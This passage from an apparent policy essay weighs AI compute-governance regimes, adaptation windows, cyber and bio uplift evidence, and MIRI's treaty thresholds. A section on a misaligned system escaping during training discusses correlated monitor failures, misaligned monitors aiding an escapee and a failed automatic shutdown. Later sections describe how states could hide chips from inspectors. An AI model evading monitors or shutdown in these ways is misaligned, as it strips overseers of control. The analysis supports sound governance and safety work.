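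Heim and Pilz expected secret sites to need conspicuous fibre-optic construction, but that part of their argument has weakened because Covenant-72B was trained over ordinary internet connections. Reinforcement learning weakens it further, because the copies of the model that attempt the tasks can be several updates out of date. In the INTELLECT-2 run, which involved more than 800 machines, generating attempts used four times as much compute as updating the weights.

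The policy scholar Milton Mueller is the most sceptical. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, he regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) aims to make such control harder by enabling networks of smaller actors to train capable models on consumer hardware. It describes this as a direct attack on the bottleneck that compute governance relies on.

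Mueller's conclusion is too strong for a capability that takes 10^27 operations. A year-long run would still need about 80,000 H100-equivalents even with no loss of efficiency, and regulators could notice that many missing from a registry without controlling every computer. At 10^24 operations, the run would need only about 80, which makes his objection much harder to answer. MIRI's case also depends on governments finding nearly all existing chips, which smuggling has already made difficult.

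A registry of data-centre chips would not cover most of the machines that Agora used, because they were consumer hardware. Reaching 10^24 operations would take about 39 times as much computation as Agora's run. If volunteer networks grew that large, regulators would have to accept the gap or move to level 5 and track home graphics cards.

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, thinks advances in distributed training are hard to reverse and wants governments to start tracking chips before they decide whether to restrict AI. He suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them access through cloud companies instead. The chips would then stay in a few large data centres that inspectors can find.

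## Judging how much spread defenders can absorb

Most controls on AI delay the spread of a capability rather than prevent it, because the compute needed to build that capability keeps falling. Whether a delay is enough depends on what defenders can do with the time. If hospitals and banks can repair their software before attackers get a good hacking model, the regime only has to last until they finish. But if one attacker could start a pandemic that nobody can stop, the regime has to prevent the capability from spreading at all, at least until a defence exists.

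### How the balance changes as both sides invest

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that it can change direction as both sides invest more, though people often treat it as fixed for a given technology.

Suppose that a program has N flaws nobody knows about. An attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D. In their model, the attacker can then expect to hold A × (1 − D ÷ N) flaws that still work. For a program with 100 flaws:

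| Flaws each side finds | Working flaws left to the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort helps the attacker. Later, the defender has found nearly all of them, so most of the attacker's discoveries are useless. AI tools that make flaws easier to find move both sides down the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a defensive line leaves gaps until it is fully manned.

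The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover every point of attack, which isn't always possible. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target. If both sides fire ten, one missile gets through on average, and if both fire a hundred, ten do. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but engineered viruses probably resemble missiles more than software flaws. Nobody can vaccinate people against every possible virus, and one that gets through spreads by itself.

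The software model also assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they fix only one in ten, an attacker in the third row still has 82 usable flaws instead of 9, and more searching by both sides never shifts the balance towards defence.

### The adaptation window as a test

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) distinguishes controls on the frontier from controls on a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Frontier controls can concentrate on a few huge computing clusters, while controls on a fixed capability have to cover more people every year. Toner imagines a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

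Toner would therefore rely on the adaptation window, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Governments can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier or by modestly delaying their spread. Horowitz and Kahn similarly see export controls as a way to gain time, which a government then has to use well.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the measures societies could take in this time into three groups. Avoidance makes an attack harder or riskier to attempt, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage. Countries could prepare for attacks on a power grid, for instance, by cooperating to prosecute hackers (avoidance), using AI to find and fix flaws (defence), and giving hospitals backup power (remedy).

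These ideas suggest testing any dangerous capability by whether defenders can deploy the defence before the capability becomes widely available. Deployment time runs from when defenders know enough to begin work until the defence is in place at nearly every important target, which can be long after the defence is invented.

If the defence would be a year late, the regime has to delay attackers by another year. Where attackers must train their own model, this means cutting the compute they can use. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a one-year delay takes a threefold cut and a two-year delay takes a ninefold cut. If it falls twentyfold a year, the cuts are twentyfold and 400-fold. If a developer publishes the weights, the delay ends that day for anyone with the hardware to run them.

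### Software security

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it considered the model too dangerous. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and open-source developers access so that they could repair important software first.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well models turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

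The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

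The adaptation window for these skills was probably four to eleven months. If other closed developers needed seven months to match Mythos Preview, and open developers needed another four, which was GLM-5.2's lag in hacking, anyone could download a similar model by about March 2027. If only the four-month lag applied, the date would have been August 2026.

Repairs to open-source software have been much slower than that. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger showed 217 flaws fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to a count by the security firm VulnCheck reported in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 new fixes in the previous eight weeks. At that pace, fixing the rest would take nearly 50 years.

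The ledger undercounts repairs because, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 patched out of 5,087, or 12% rather than 4%. Some reports also need no repair. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 reports they had published and rated six as minor.

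Even so, people cannot check the findings as fast as the models produce them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), outside reviewers had checked 5,008 possible flaws by late August and 6,376 by 2 November. At that rate, checking the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human checking as the bottleneck and announces a tool that lets maintainers sort the findings themselves. The tool removes Anthropic's queue but gives volunteers more work.

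Large companies have moved faster. In an early update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Their customers still have to install the patches, and Moody's found in October 2026 that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

| Defender | Evidence on speed | Is a window of 4 to 11 months enough? |
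|---|---|---|
| Large software companies | Several times more patches within weeks | Probably |
| Open-source maintainers | 4% to 12% of reported flaws fixed after seven months | No |
| Organisations that install the patches | Typically three months for exploited flaws | Only if the patch arrives early |

The PHP emergency shows what defenders can do when they concentrate on one problem. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. According to The Next Web, its developers released urgent fixes on 21 October 2026 for two critical flaws that researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models. Word had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported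 mass attacks, according to SC Media UK.

Defenders found these flaws first, as the adaptation window is meant to allow. But attackers began exploiting them within five days of the patch, and website owners usually take three months to install a patch. Owners can respond to one such emergency, but they could not respond to one every week.

Attackers have not yet exploited most of the newly discovered flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 recorded flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, while the share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, attackers exploited about 1,400 flaws, up from fewer than 700 in 2025. The figures don't measure the damage each flaw caused. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, mentions recent cyberattacks in the United States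 and elsewhere but doesn't say whether AI played a part.

Attackers and defenders now probably find many of the same flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic will usually give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before publishing the details (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Anthropic shortened the deadline because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, according to Zorz (2026) in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect such overlap to help defenders, but it helps only after defenders install a fix.

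A regime that delays the spread of hacking skills is therefore worthwhile even if it is temporary. Shortening the time needed for defence is also easier than lengthening the window. Paying people to check and repair open-source software could save years, while adding even one year to the window might require a twentyfold cut in attackers' compute.

### Biological attacks

Medical defences take longer than software patches. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators approved the first widely used vaccines that December. Vaccinating half the world took about another year. A vaccine developed after an attack therefore arrives too late for many victims.

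Some defences can be ready in advance. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases, developing drugs that work against many viruses, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening needs no new science, but it has to cover nearly every supplier, since an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen orders.

In 2025, Toner thought the window had already opened for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. By June 2026, CAISI had rated GLM-5.2 equal overall to a closed model from December 2025. If general ability is a fair guide to biological knowledge, the window for that level of help has probably closed, before most of the defences were ready.

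How much the spread of AI matters depends on whether its answers help people do dangerous work. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked small groups to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People who used the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

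Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus. Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five with only the internet (6.6%), too few to show a difference. On a typical single task, AI raised the success rate by an estimated factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

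Together, the trials suggest that AI gave novices a lot of knowledge but little laboratory skill. That finding applies to models from mid-2025, and today's are much more capable. The laboratory trial tested novices, so it doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist who lacks one piece of expertise.

Even a moderate effect can matter if many people try. Suppose 1,000 people would attempt an attack, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. It rises to 13% if AI makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and to 34% if the factor is 4.2. The number of attackers and their chance of success without AI are invented, but the example shows why a regulator needs laboratory trials of each new generation of models.

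Biology therefore fails the test for now. If a model would substantially help people make a pandemic virus, the regime should prevent its weights from spreading until screening and medical defences are in place, which could take years. Those defences are the only remaining protection against misuse of knowledge that open models already provide.

### A misaligned system more capable than its defenders

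Toner does not extend the argument to AI takeover, because people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Defenders usually have time to prepare because a careful developer gets a new capability before attackers do. A misaligned system that escapes during training may be the first to have the capability, which would leave defenders no time to prepare.

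One hopeful view is that many competing AI systems would contain one that escaped. Suppose the escaped system runs on 1,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 20,000 agents. Defenders using just 1% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents could run 200 times as many agents. They would also control most networks and power supplies, and could call on the police. Rival developers have a commercial reason to expose each other's failures. If AI improves gradually, defenders will also have practised on weaker systems.

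Using AI systems to defend against an escaped one works only if the defenders are about as capable as it is and do not share its faults. Suppose ten systems monitor for an attack and each has a 10% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared fault blinds them all, the chance of a miss is at least 5%, and adding more monitors won't bring it below that. Such faults are plausible because developers use similar data and methods and sometimes train models on each other's outputs. Misaligned monitors might even help the escaped system.

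Outnumbering attackers also helps defenders less when attacking is much easier than defending. Even with two hundred agents for every attacker, defenders cannot recall a virus after its release. People or machines also still have to act on a warning. In OpenAI's September incident, the alarm worked but the automatic shutdown failed.

People could lose control of AI even if no system escapes. Bernardi and colleagues describe companies, governments and armies that each hand decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. The decisions become too complicated for people to audit, so AI takes over the auditing too. Competition between AI systems could speed this up, since an organisation that kept people in charge might fall behind. Bernardi and colleagues suggest requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions and removing harmful AI systems from important posts. They also warn that some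 harm may become permanent before institutions respond. People can take these steps only while they still have the power to enforce them.

Competing AI systems can probably contain a system no more capable than they are, but they offer little protection against the first one that is far more capable. A regime meant to guard against such a system therefore has to act before or during its training. Toner's objection to nonproliferation does not apply here, because the regime targets frontier systems, and its controls can focus on the largest clusters for as long as dangerous training needs them.

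### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for relying on defences in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and developed it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They argue that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint and delays the spread of capabilities by a few months at most, because open models are only that far behind closed ones. They add that a cheaper training method could make it fail suddenly, and that the damage would be worse if society had neglected its defences in the meantime.

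Resilience means being able to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report flaws, and better screening of DNA orders. They also worry that a government trying to stop capabilities from spreading might have to license models, ban open weights, and restrict the movement of researchers.

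They support their case with the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers have long been far better than people at finding some kinds of flaw. Although anyone could download them, they came to be used mainly for defense. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because turning a crash into a working attack still took an expert, and Epoch AI found the clearest jump in that skill.

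Their estimate of a few months also applies to a world where developers are allowed to publish powerful models. Stricter rules could extend that time, though Kapoor and Narayanan think such rules would restrict liberty too much.

The best reply is that building resilience takes time. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that it needs laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government is bad at all of this. Slower defenders have more need of a delay. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, since they think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. For most cyberattacks, then, they and the supporters of a temporary regime disagree mainly about how much delay is worth its drawbacks.

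They disagree more deeply about irreversible harms. If a defence stops 90% of attacks and ten people try, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through. If that one could start a pandemic, a regime also has to keep the number of capable attackers close to zero while the defence remains imperfect.

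## Choosing the weakest regime that covers the estimates

Once a government has made the eight estimates, it can start with no restrictions and add only those that an estimate shows are necessary. Starting with a strict regime and removing controls tends to work less well, because almost any control slightly reduces some imaginable risk and so seems worth keeping.

### From estimates to a level

The procedure has six steps:

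1. State the harm, the tolerable chance of it, and how long the regime has to work.
2. Make each estimate for the last day of that period as well as the first.
3. Start at level 0 and look for an estimate that defeats it.
4. Move up to the lowest level that deals with that estimate, then check again.
5. If using a finished model is dangerous, add release and weight controls, whatever the level.
6. Vary each estimate across its plausible range to see which one changes the answer.

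Step 4 can skip levels. If a rival government already owns enough chips, a ban on selling it more (level 2) comes too late, and the next candidate is inspection (level 3). Step 6 shows which estimate is most worth researching further.

| Level | Sufficient if | Estimate whose change defeats it first |
|---|---|---|
| 0: adaptation | Defenders finish before the capability spreads, and society can survive a few failures | The time defenders need |
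| 1: reporting | The few capable developers are known and act on evidence of danger | Motives, if one developer races or hides |
| 2: chip supply | Dangerous training takes more chips than restricted countries have or can make | Chips already beyond control |
| 3: facilities and training | Dangerous training takes more chips than anyone can hide, in one place or many | Hidden chips if the threat is a state; the falling compute requirement if it is a small group |
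| 4: research | Better methods come from researchers whom governments can identify | The rate at which the requirement falls, if AI systems or lone theorists find new methods |
| 5: consumer hardware | The danger takes fast hardware, and its makers can build in limits | The compute required, once old or ordinary devices are enough |
| 6: individuals | Authorities stop nearly every attempt and do not abuse their power | The number of people who try |

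If the harm comes from use, one developer that publishes its weights can defeat several of these levels at once, so step 5 applies to all of them.

Level 1 imposes little burden while its condition holds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that only a few companies can do frontier training, and only once or twice a year, so rules that apply only to very large runs affect hardly anyone else.

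The procedure can also show that no level is strict enough. If even level 6 leaves more risk than the government set out to allow, the government has to accept more risk, aim for a shorter period, or act before the estimate that makes every level inadequate comes true.

### Case 1: A rival state and a very large training run

Suppose the harm is a misaligned system that nobody can shut down, and the danger arises during training. Suppose also that training one takes 10^27 operations, that few actors can afford this, and that the compute requirement falls by a factor of three each year. The regime has to work for five years.

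Level 0 fails because a system that escapes during training would give defenders no time to prepare. Level 1 fails if developers are racing each other, and level 2 fails because smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of chips.

Level 3 initially leaves a wide margin. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the largest cluster an owner could leave unregistered has 16 chips and performs about 2×10^23 operations a year, about one five-thousandth of the compute needed. If the compute needed falls 3x a year, such a cluster would be sufficient in 7.8 years. If research limits slowed the fall to 1.5x a year, it would take 21 years.

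A state with 100,000 hidden chips could start today and perform 10^27 operations in less than ten months. The threat from rival states, rather than hobbyists, determines how strict the regime has to be.

Whether a state could hide that many chips is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can mostly detect sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, chiefly by their cooling towers. A program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts, about the size of a 10,000-chip site, and missed all four below it. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. If the owner deliberately hides the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even 100,000 chips would go undetected, though they think hiding that many would be difficult.

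*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a state could hide data centers under the sea. A state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents there, but the cost and delay would make sense only if its main aim was concealment. Data centers in mines with their own power supply would be easier to maintain and might be easier to build unnoticed.

A state could also split the chips across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each. Epoch AI's estimate of the efficiency lost in low-communication training implies that 20 such clusters would need about 1.8 times as much compute as a single site, so the run would take 17 months instead of ten.

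Hiding a run also gets easier each year. A year-long run needs about 80,000 chips today, but if that number falls threefold each year, it will need only 10,000 in less than two years. Inspectors can't count on satellites to find a site that small, so the regime's deadline is about two years away rather than 7.8.

For a five-year regime, inspectors would have to be confident that no rival was hiding more than about 330 chips. If research limits slowed the yearly fall in that threshold to 1.5x, it would be about 10,500 chips, close to the size that satellites can detect. The weakest regime that covers the estimates is therefore level 3, agreed between the main powers, plus the research limits of level 4. If the regime only had to last 18 months, level 3 alone might be enough.

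The choice of regime depends most on the estimate of hidden chips. Halving the largest unregistered cluster to eight chips would gain less than eight months against hobbyists and no time against a state. Reducing a rival's possible hidden stock from 100,000 chips to 10,000 would gain nearly two years.

Counting chips is more useful than looking for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that tracing owners would leave about a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips unaccounted for. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Negotiators should therefore start counting chips before they announce any limits.

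### Case 2: A hacking capability about to reach open weights

Now suppose a closed model can already break into ordinary company networks, and an open developer will publish an equally capable one in four months. Each attack would be damaging but survivable. Defenders need a year to repair the most important systems, so they will finish eight months after the open model is released.

Training controls do little here. A compute cap has no effect on a model that the open developer has already trained. If the model has not been trained yet, the cap would have to cut the developer's compute about sevenfold to gain eight months, assuming that followers' compute requirements fall 20x a year. The developer's own government would also have to enforce the cap within weeks.

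Two other measures would close the gap directly. One is a rule delaying publication of the weights by eight months, which would work if the developer's government cooperated. The other is tripling the speed of repairs, which a government can pay for without anyone else's consent. A government could also combine the two by doubling the speed of repairs and delaying publication by two months.

The delay works only while the weights stay secret. Barnett notes that ordinary training already leaves copies of a model on many chips, and that nobody knows how to prove to other states that a developer has deleted them all. If only a small group has the weights, the authorities might prevent further spread, but they could not verify that they had. Defenders should therefore plan for the day the model becomes available, even under a strict release rule.

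The weakest sufficient regime is level 0 with release and weight controls. Adding a reporting duty from level 1 would help, because defenders could start work as soon as a closed developer noticed the capability.

The choice of regime depends most on how quickly defenders can make repairs. If they needed four months, they could manage without restrictions. If they needed a decade, as volunteers who maintain open-source software might at their recent pace, no plausible publication delay would be long enough, and nearly all the effort should go into repairs. A tenfold error in the estimate of training compute would not change the choice, because a model with the capability already exists.

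### Case 3: A method that needs only one chip

In the third case, researchers discover a training method that reduces the compute needed for a catastrophic capability to 10^22 operations. One H100-equivalent could perform these in about ten months, and 16 could perform them in 18 days.

Level 3 fails because inspectors would have to account for every AI chip in the world. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, even a hundred chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container, cooled by air-conditioning units like those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Astral Codex Ten concludes that once academic-grade hardware is enough, rival governments can no longer make an agreement that works without trust, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

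A cap on computing would probably not have prevented the discovery either, since Barnett found that many past innovations needed little hardware.

Level 4 can still help while few people know the method. The government could classify it, as it does with weapons designs, and forbid further work. If ten people know the method and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is 18%. With 50 people, the chance is 64%. Other researchers may also discover the method independently.

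If the method leaked, level 5 could require new chips to refuse unapproved programs, but owners would keep their old chips. Level 6 would cover the old chips too, by monitoring their owners. Even so, if 1,000 people a year tried to use the method and the authorities had a 99.9% chance of stopping each one, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded that year.

The number of people who have the method and would use it therefore matters most. Revising the compute estimate hardly helps, because the 16-chip limit would work again only if the true requirement were more than 20 times the estimate.

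The government should put most of its effort into defence if the harm is survivable, but no level of restriction is reliably sufficient if the harm is extinction. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds thinks superintelligence might take only 10^20 operations, or about 27 hours on one H100. The commenter argues that enforcing a limit that low would be so impractical that a plan should not depend on it.

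That advice is sensible, but it doesn't include an alternative. The best chance of avoiding case 3 is to limit the relevant research before anyone knows whether such a method exists. Those limits would burden researchers for years and might prove unnecessary.

### Weighing a weak regime against a strict one

A government never knows which case it is in. A regime that is too weak may fail to prevent the harm. If it is too strict, people lose some of the benefits of AI, officials intrude on more lives, and power concentrates in the body that controls the chips. States may also abandon an agreement they find too burdensome.

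For superintelligence, the lost benefits could be enormous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day without it. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. Launching it then increases their life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

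(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

This calculation compares launching immediately with never launching, and counts only people already alive. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay is usually short, at most a few years. It is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is making slow but useful progress. Anyone who also values future generations would accept much longer delays, since extinction would prevent those lives. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might be too short.

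They accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers, but think the present course is worse because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. This is a reasonable argument for strict controls on superintelligence, but it does not justify creating such powers to prevent ordinary cyberattacks.

Strict agreements can also collapse. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before expiring in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that hostile states will accept intrusive inspections. The history supports his point, but it also suggests that relying on such inspections for 50 years would be a large risk.

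If an agreement collapses, the world may be worse off than if it had never had one. Bostrom warns that chips and better algorithms could accumulate during a pause and produce a sudden, riskier advance when it ends.

Barnett considers a state's refusal to accept inspections reversible, but the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse. A published algorithm or a trained dangerous model is almost impossible to take back. This favours tracking chips early, which is cheap, and being especially cautious about research and training that nobody could undo.

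A government can also decide in advance how it will respond to new evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, developers keep testing a system, and the best plan is a rule for acting on the results instead of a fixed launch date. A regulator could similarly promise to tighten inspections if an audit found 10,000 chips missing, and to relax research limits if the compute requirement stopped falling. Such rules depend on a warning arriving in time, which Barnett doubts will happen because nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, and says the right response is to brake. But Bostrom points out that people also die each day that AI is delayed, so the comparison does not settle how much to slow development.

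### Separating disagreements about facts from disagreements about values

An expected-harm calculation can show why two people want different regimes. Suppose they are choosing between levels 1 and 3 for the next ten years. A catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and level 1 imposes a burden of one unit. The expected harm of a level is its burden plus the chance of catastrophe under that level multiplied by 1,000.

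| Person | Risk at level 1 | Risk at level 3 | Burden of level 3 | Expected cost of level 1 | Expected cost of level 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 2% | 20 | 101 | 40 | Level 3 |
| Ben | 1% | 0.2% | 20 | 11 | 22 | Level 1 |
| Carla | 4% | 1% | 20 | 41 | 30 | Level 3 |
| David | 4% | 1% | 80 | 41 | 90 | Level 1 |

Ana and Ben have the same values but choose different regimes because Ana thinks a catastrophe is ten times as likely as Ben does. Better evidence about compute or hidden chips could bring their choices closer. Carla and David agree on every probability, but David minds intrusion and concentrated power four times as much as Carla does. More research on chips will not resolve their disagreement, though safeguards that made inspections less intrusive might.

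Level 3 is worthwhile for anyone who thinks it reduces the risk by more than its extra burden divided by 1,000. That threshold is 1.9 percentage points for Ana, Ben and Carla, and 7.9 for David, so David would be almost indifferent if he accepted Ana's estimates.

The possibility of collapse can change the choice. Suppose that the level 3 agreement has a 30% chance of failing at the outset. If failure returned the risk to 4%, Carla's expected cost for level 3 would rise from 30 to 39, still below the 41 for level 1. If failure also set off a race that raised the risk to 6%, the expected cost for level 3 would be 45, and she would prefer level 1.

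### Common errors in sizing a regime

A regime's compute limits must work until its last year, but many planners base them on the compute a dangerous capability requires today. MIRI imagines its treaty taking effect in one to two years. If negotiations take two years and the treaty then has to work for five, its limits must still hold in the seventh year. If the compute requirement falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^27 operations now would by then take about 4.6×10^23. A cap of 10^24, which looks a thousand times stricter than necessary today, would be too high. The requirement can also fall suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut it 7.2-fold, which equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

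Planners can also double-count a threat. Suppose a better training method cuts the compute requirement tenfold, so ten times as many companies can build the dangerous model. Someone who lists "cheaper training" and "more actors" as separate tenfold increases in risk will conclude that the risk has grown a hundredfold. Barnett's table of which developments cause or worsen others is useful for catching this mistake.

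Safety margins can multiply in the same way. If a planner multiplies four independent and equally uncertain estimates, using for each a pessimistic value with a 10% chance of being too mild, the combined figure has only about a 0.5% chance of being too mild. That may be the right level of caution against extinction, but a planner who meant to accept a 10% risk would end up with a far stricter regime than intended. It is better to combine the central estimates first and add one margin at the end.

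Another error is to treat a delay as a permanent barrier. Scher and colleagues expect an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A US-China agreement that did not bind other countries might gain a couple of years. Such delays are valuable if defenders or safety researchers have a plan for using them. A law that imposes a delay should therefore state the date its protection is likely to run out, the work that must be finished by then, and who will pay for that work.

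## Finding the threat assumptions inside published proposals

People who propose AI controls rarely list every threat assumption behind them, but a reader can work out most of them from the rules. Asking what could go wrong without a rule reveals the assumption that makes it necessary. The reader can then check whether the rule is sufficient, which requires that nobody could cause the harm while obeying the rule or by breaking it unnoticed.

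Suppose a senator wants to ban clusters of more than 1,000 chips for ten years, and expects the compute needed for a dangerous capability to fall threefold a year. Over ten years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 59,000. The ban would therefore work for the full ten years only if the capability would take at least 59 million chips today, about three times the world's estimated stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. The senator must think the danger is very remote, expect the decline to slow, or have overlooked this calculation.

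Exemptions are also informative. People leave something unregulated because they think it is harmless or because they think nobody could enforce a rule against it, and a number given without an explanation doesn't show which reason applies.

### Why MIRI's limits are so low

Scher and colleagues explain the numbers in the agreement they drafted for MIRI, so readers have to guess less about the threat assumptions behind them. The agreement would ban training above 10^24 operations because they don't expect models trained with less to be dangerous with the methods of mid-2025. They set the cap slightly below the compute used to train the leading models of that time, to allow for better methods.

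A separate cap of 10^23 operations applies to further training of models that exist when the agreement starts. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and many of them had public weights. Scher and colleagues reason that governments can't stop people from using these models but can stop anyone from altering them on a large scale. Yet the fine-tuning example given earlier took only 6×10^19 operations, less than 1/1,600 of the cap. The cap would therefore not stop anyone from removing a model's safeguards, so it makes sense only if the aim is to prevent superintelligence rather than misuse of existing models.

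Monitoring starts at 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s could perform in about a week. A hobbyist would not do that much training by accident, and models trained with that much computation have so far seemed innocuous. Watching these runs could also help inspectors detect violations of the research ban. If a model trained with 10^23 operations suddenly matched older ones trained with 10^24, they would know that someone had found a better method.

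Scher and colleagues set the limit on unregistered clusters at 16 chips partly because a cluster that size would take two years to reach the training cap, and partly because of what inspectors can find. They think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. They stopped at 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce, although they would consider 8. The limit is therefore weak evidence of how much hardware they consider safe. MIRI has since proposed adding a memory limit.

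The research restrictions are needed because the halt could have to last decades. Suppose superintelligence would take 10^27 operations with today's methods. If that requirement fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop below the cap in a little over six years. For the cap to hold for thirty years, the restrictions would have to slow the fall to a factor of about 1.26 each year.

The list of restricted research in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) is accordingly broad, covering more efficient training, training across distant sites, better AI chips and the methods for making them. The *Summary* cites as one precedent the American "born secret" doctrine, which classifies information about nuclear weapons from the moment it exists. Nobody has shown that such rules could slow AI research this much. Scher and colleagues also accept that the agreement would fail if someone developed a completely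 different approach to AI that needed little compute.

The agreement also depends on no dangerous model existing when it starts, because Scher and colleagues designed it to control training. They say that a model able to cause a catastrophe in use, or to automate much of AI research, would call for more invasive controls on running models. It was reasonable in November 2025 to assume that no such model existed. Five months later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills. Those skills pose a much smaller danger than the one MIRI has in mind, but the danger does arise when the model is used.

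MIRI's enforcement rules show how much cheating it expects. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, during which the others try to ensure that it cannot build a superintelligence. As a last resort, members may attack a facility with cyber or military force, which implies that MIRI does not trust inspections and sanctions to work every time.

### Why Plan A lets AI keep improving

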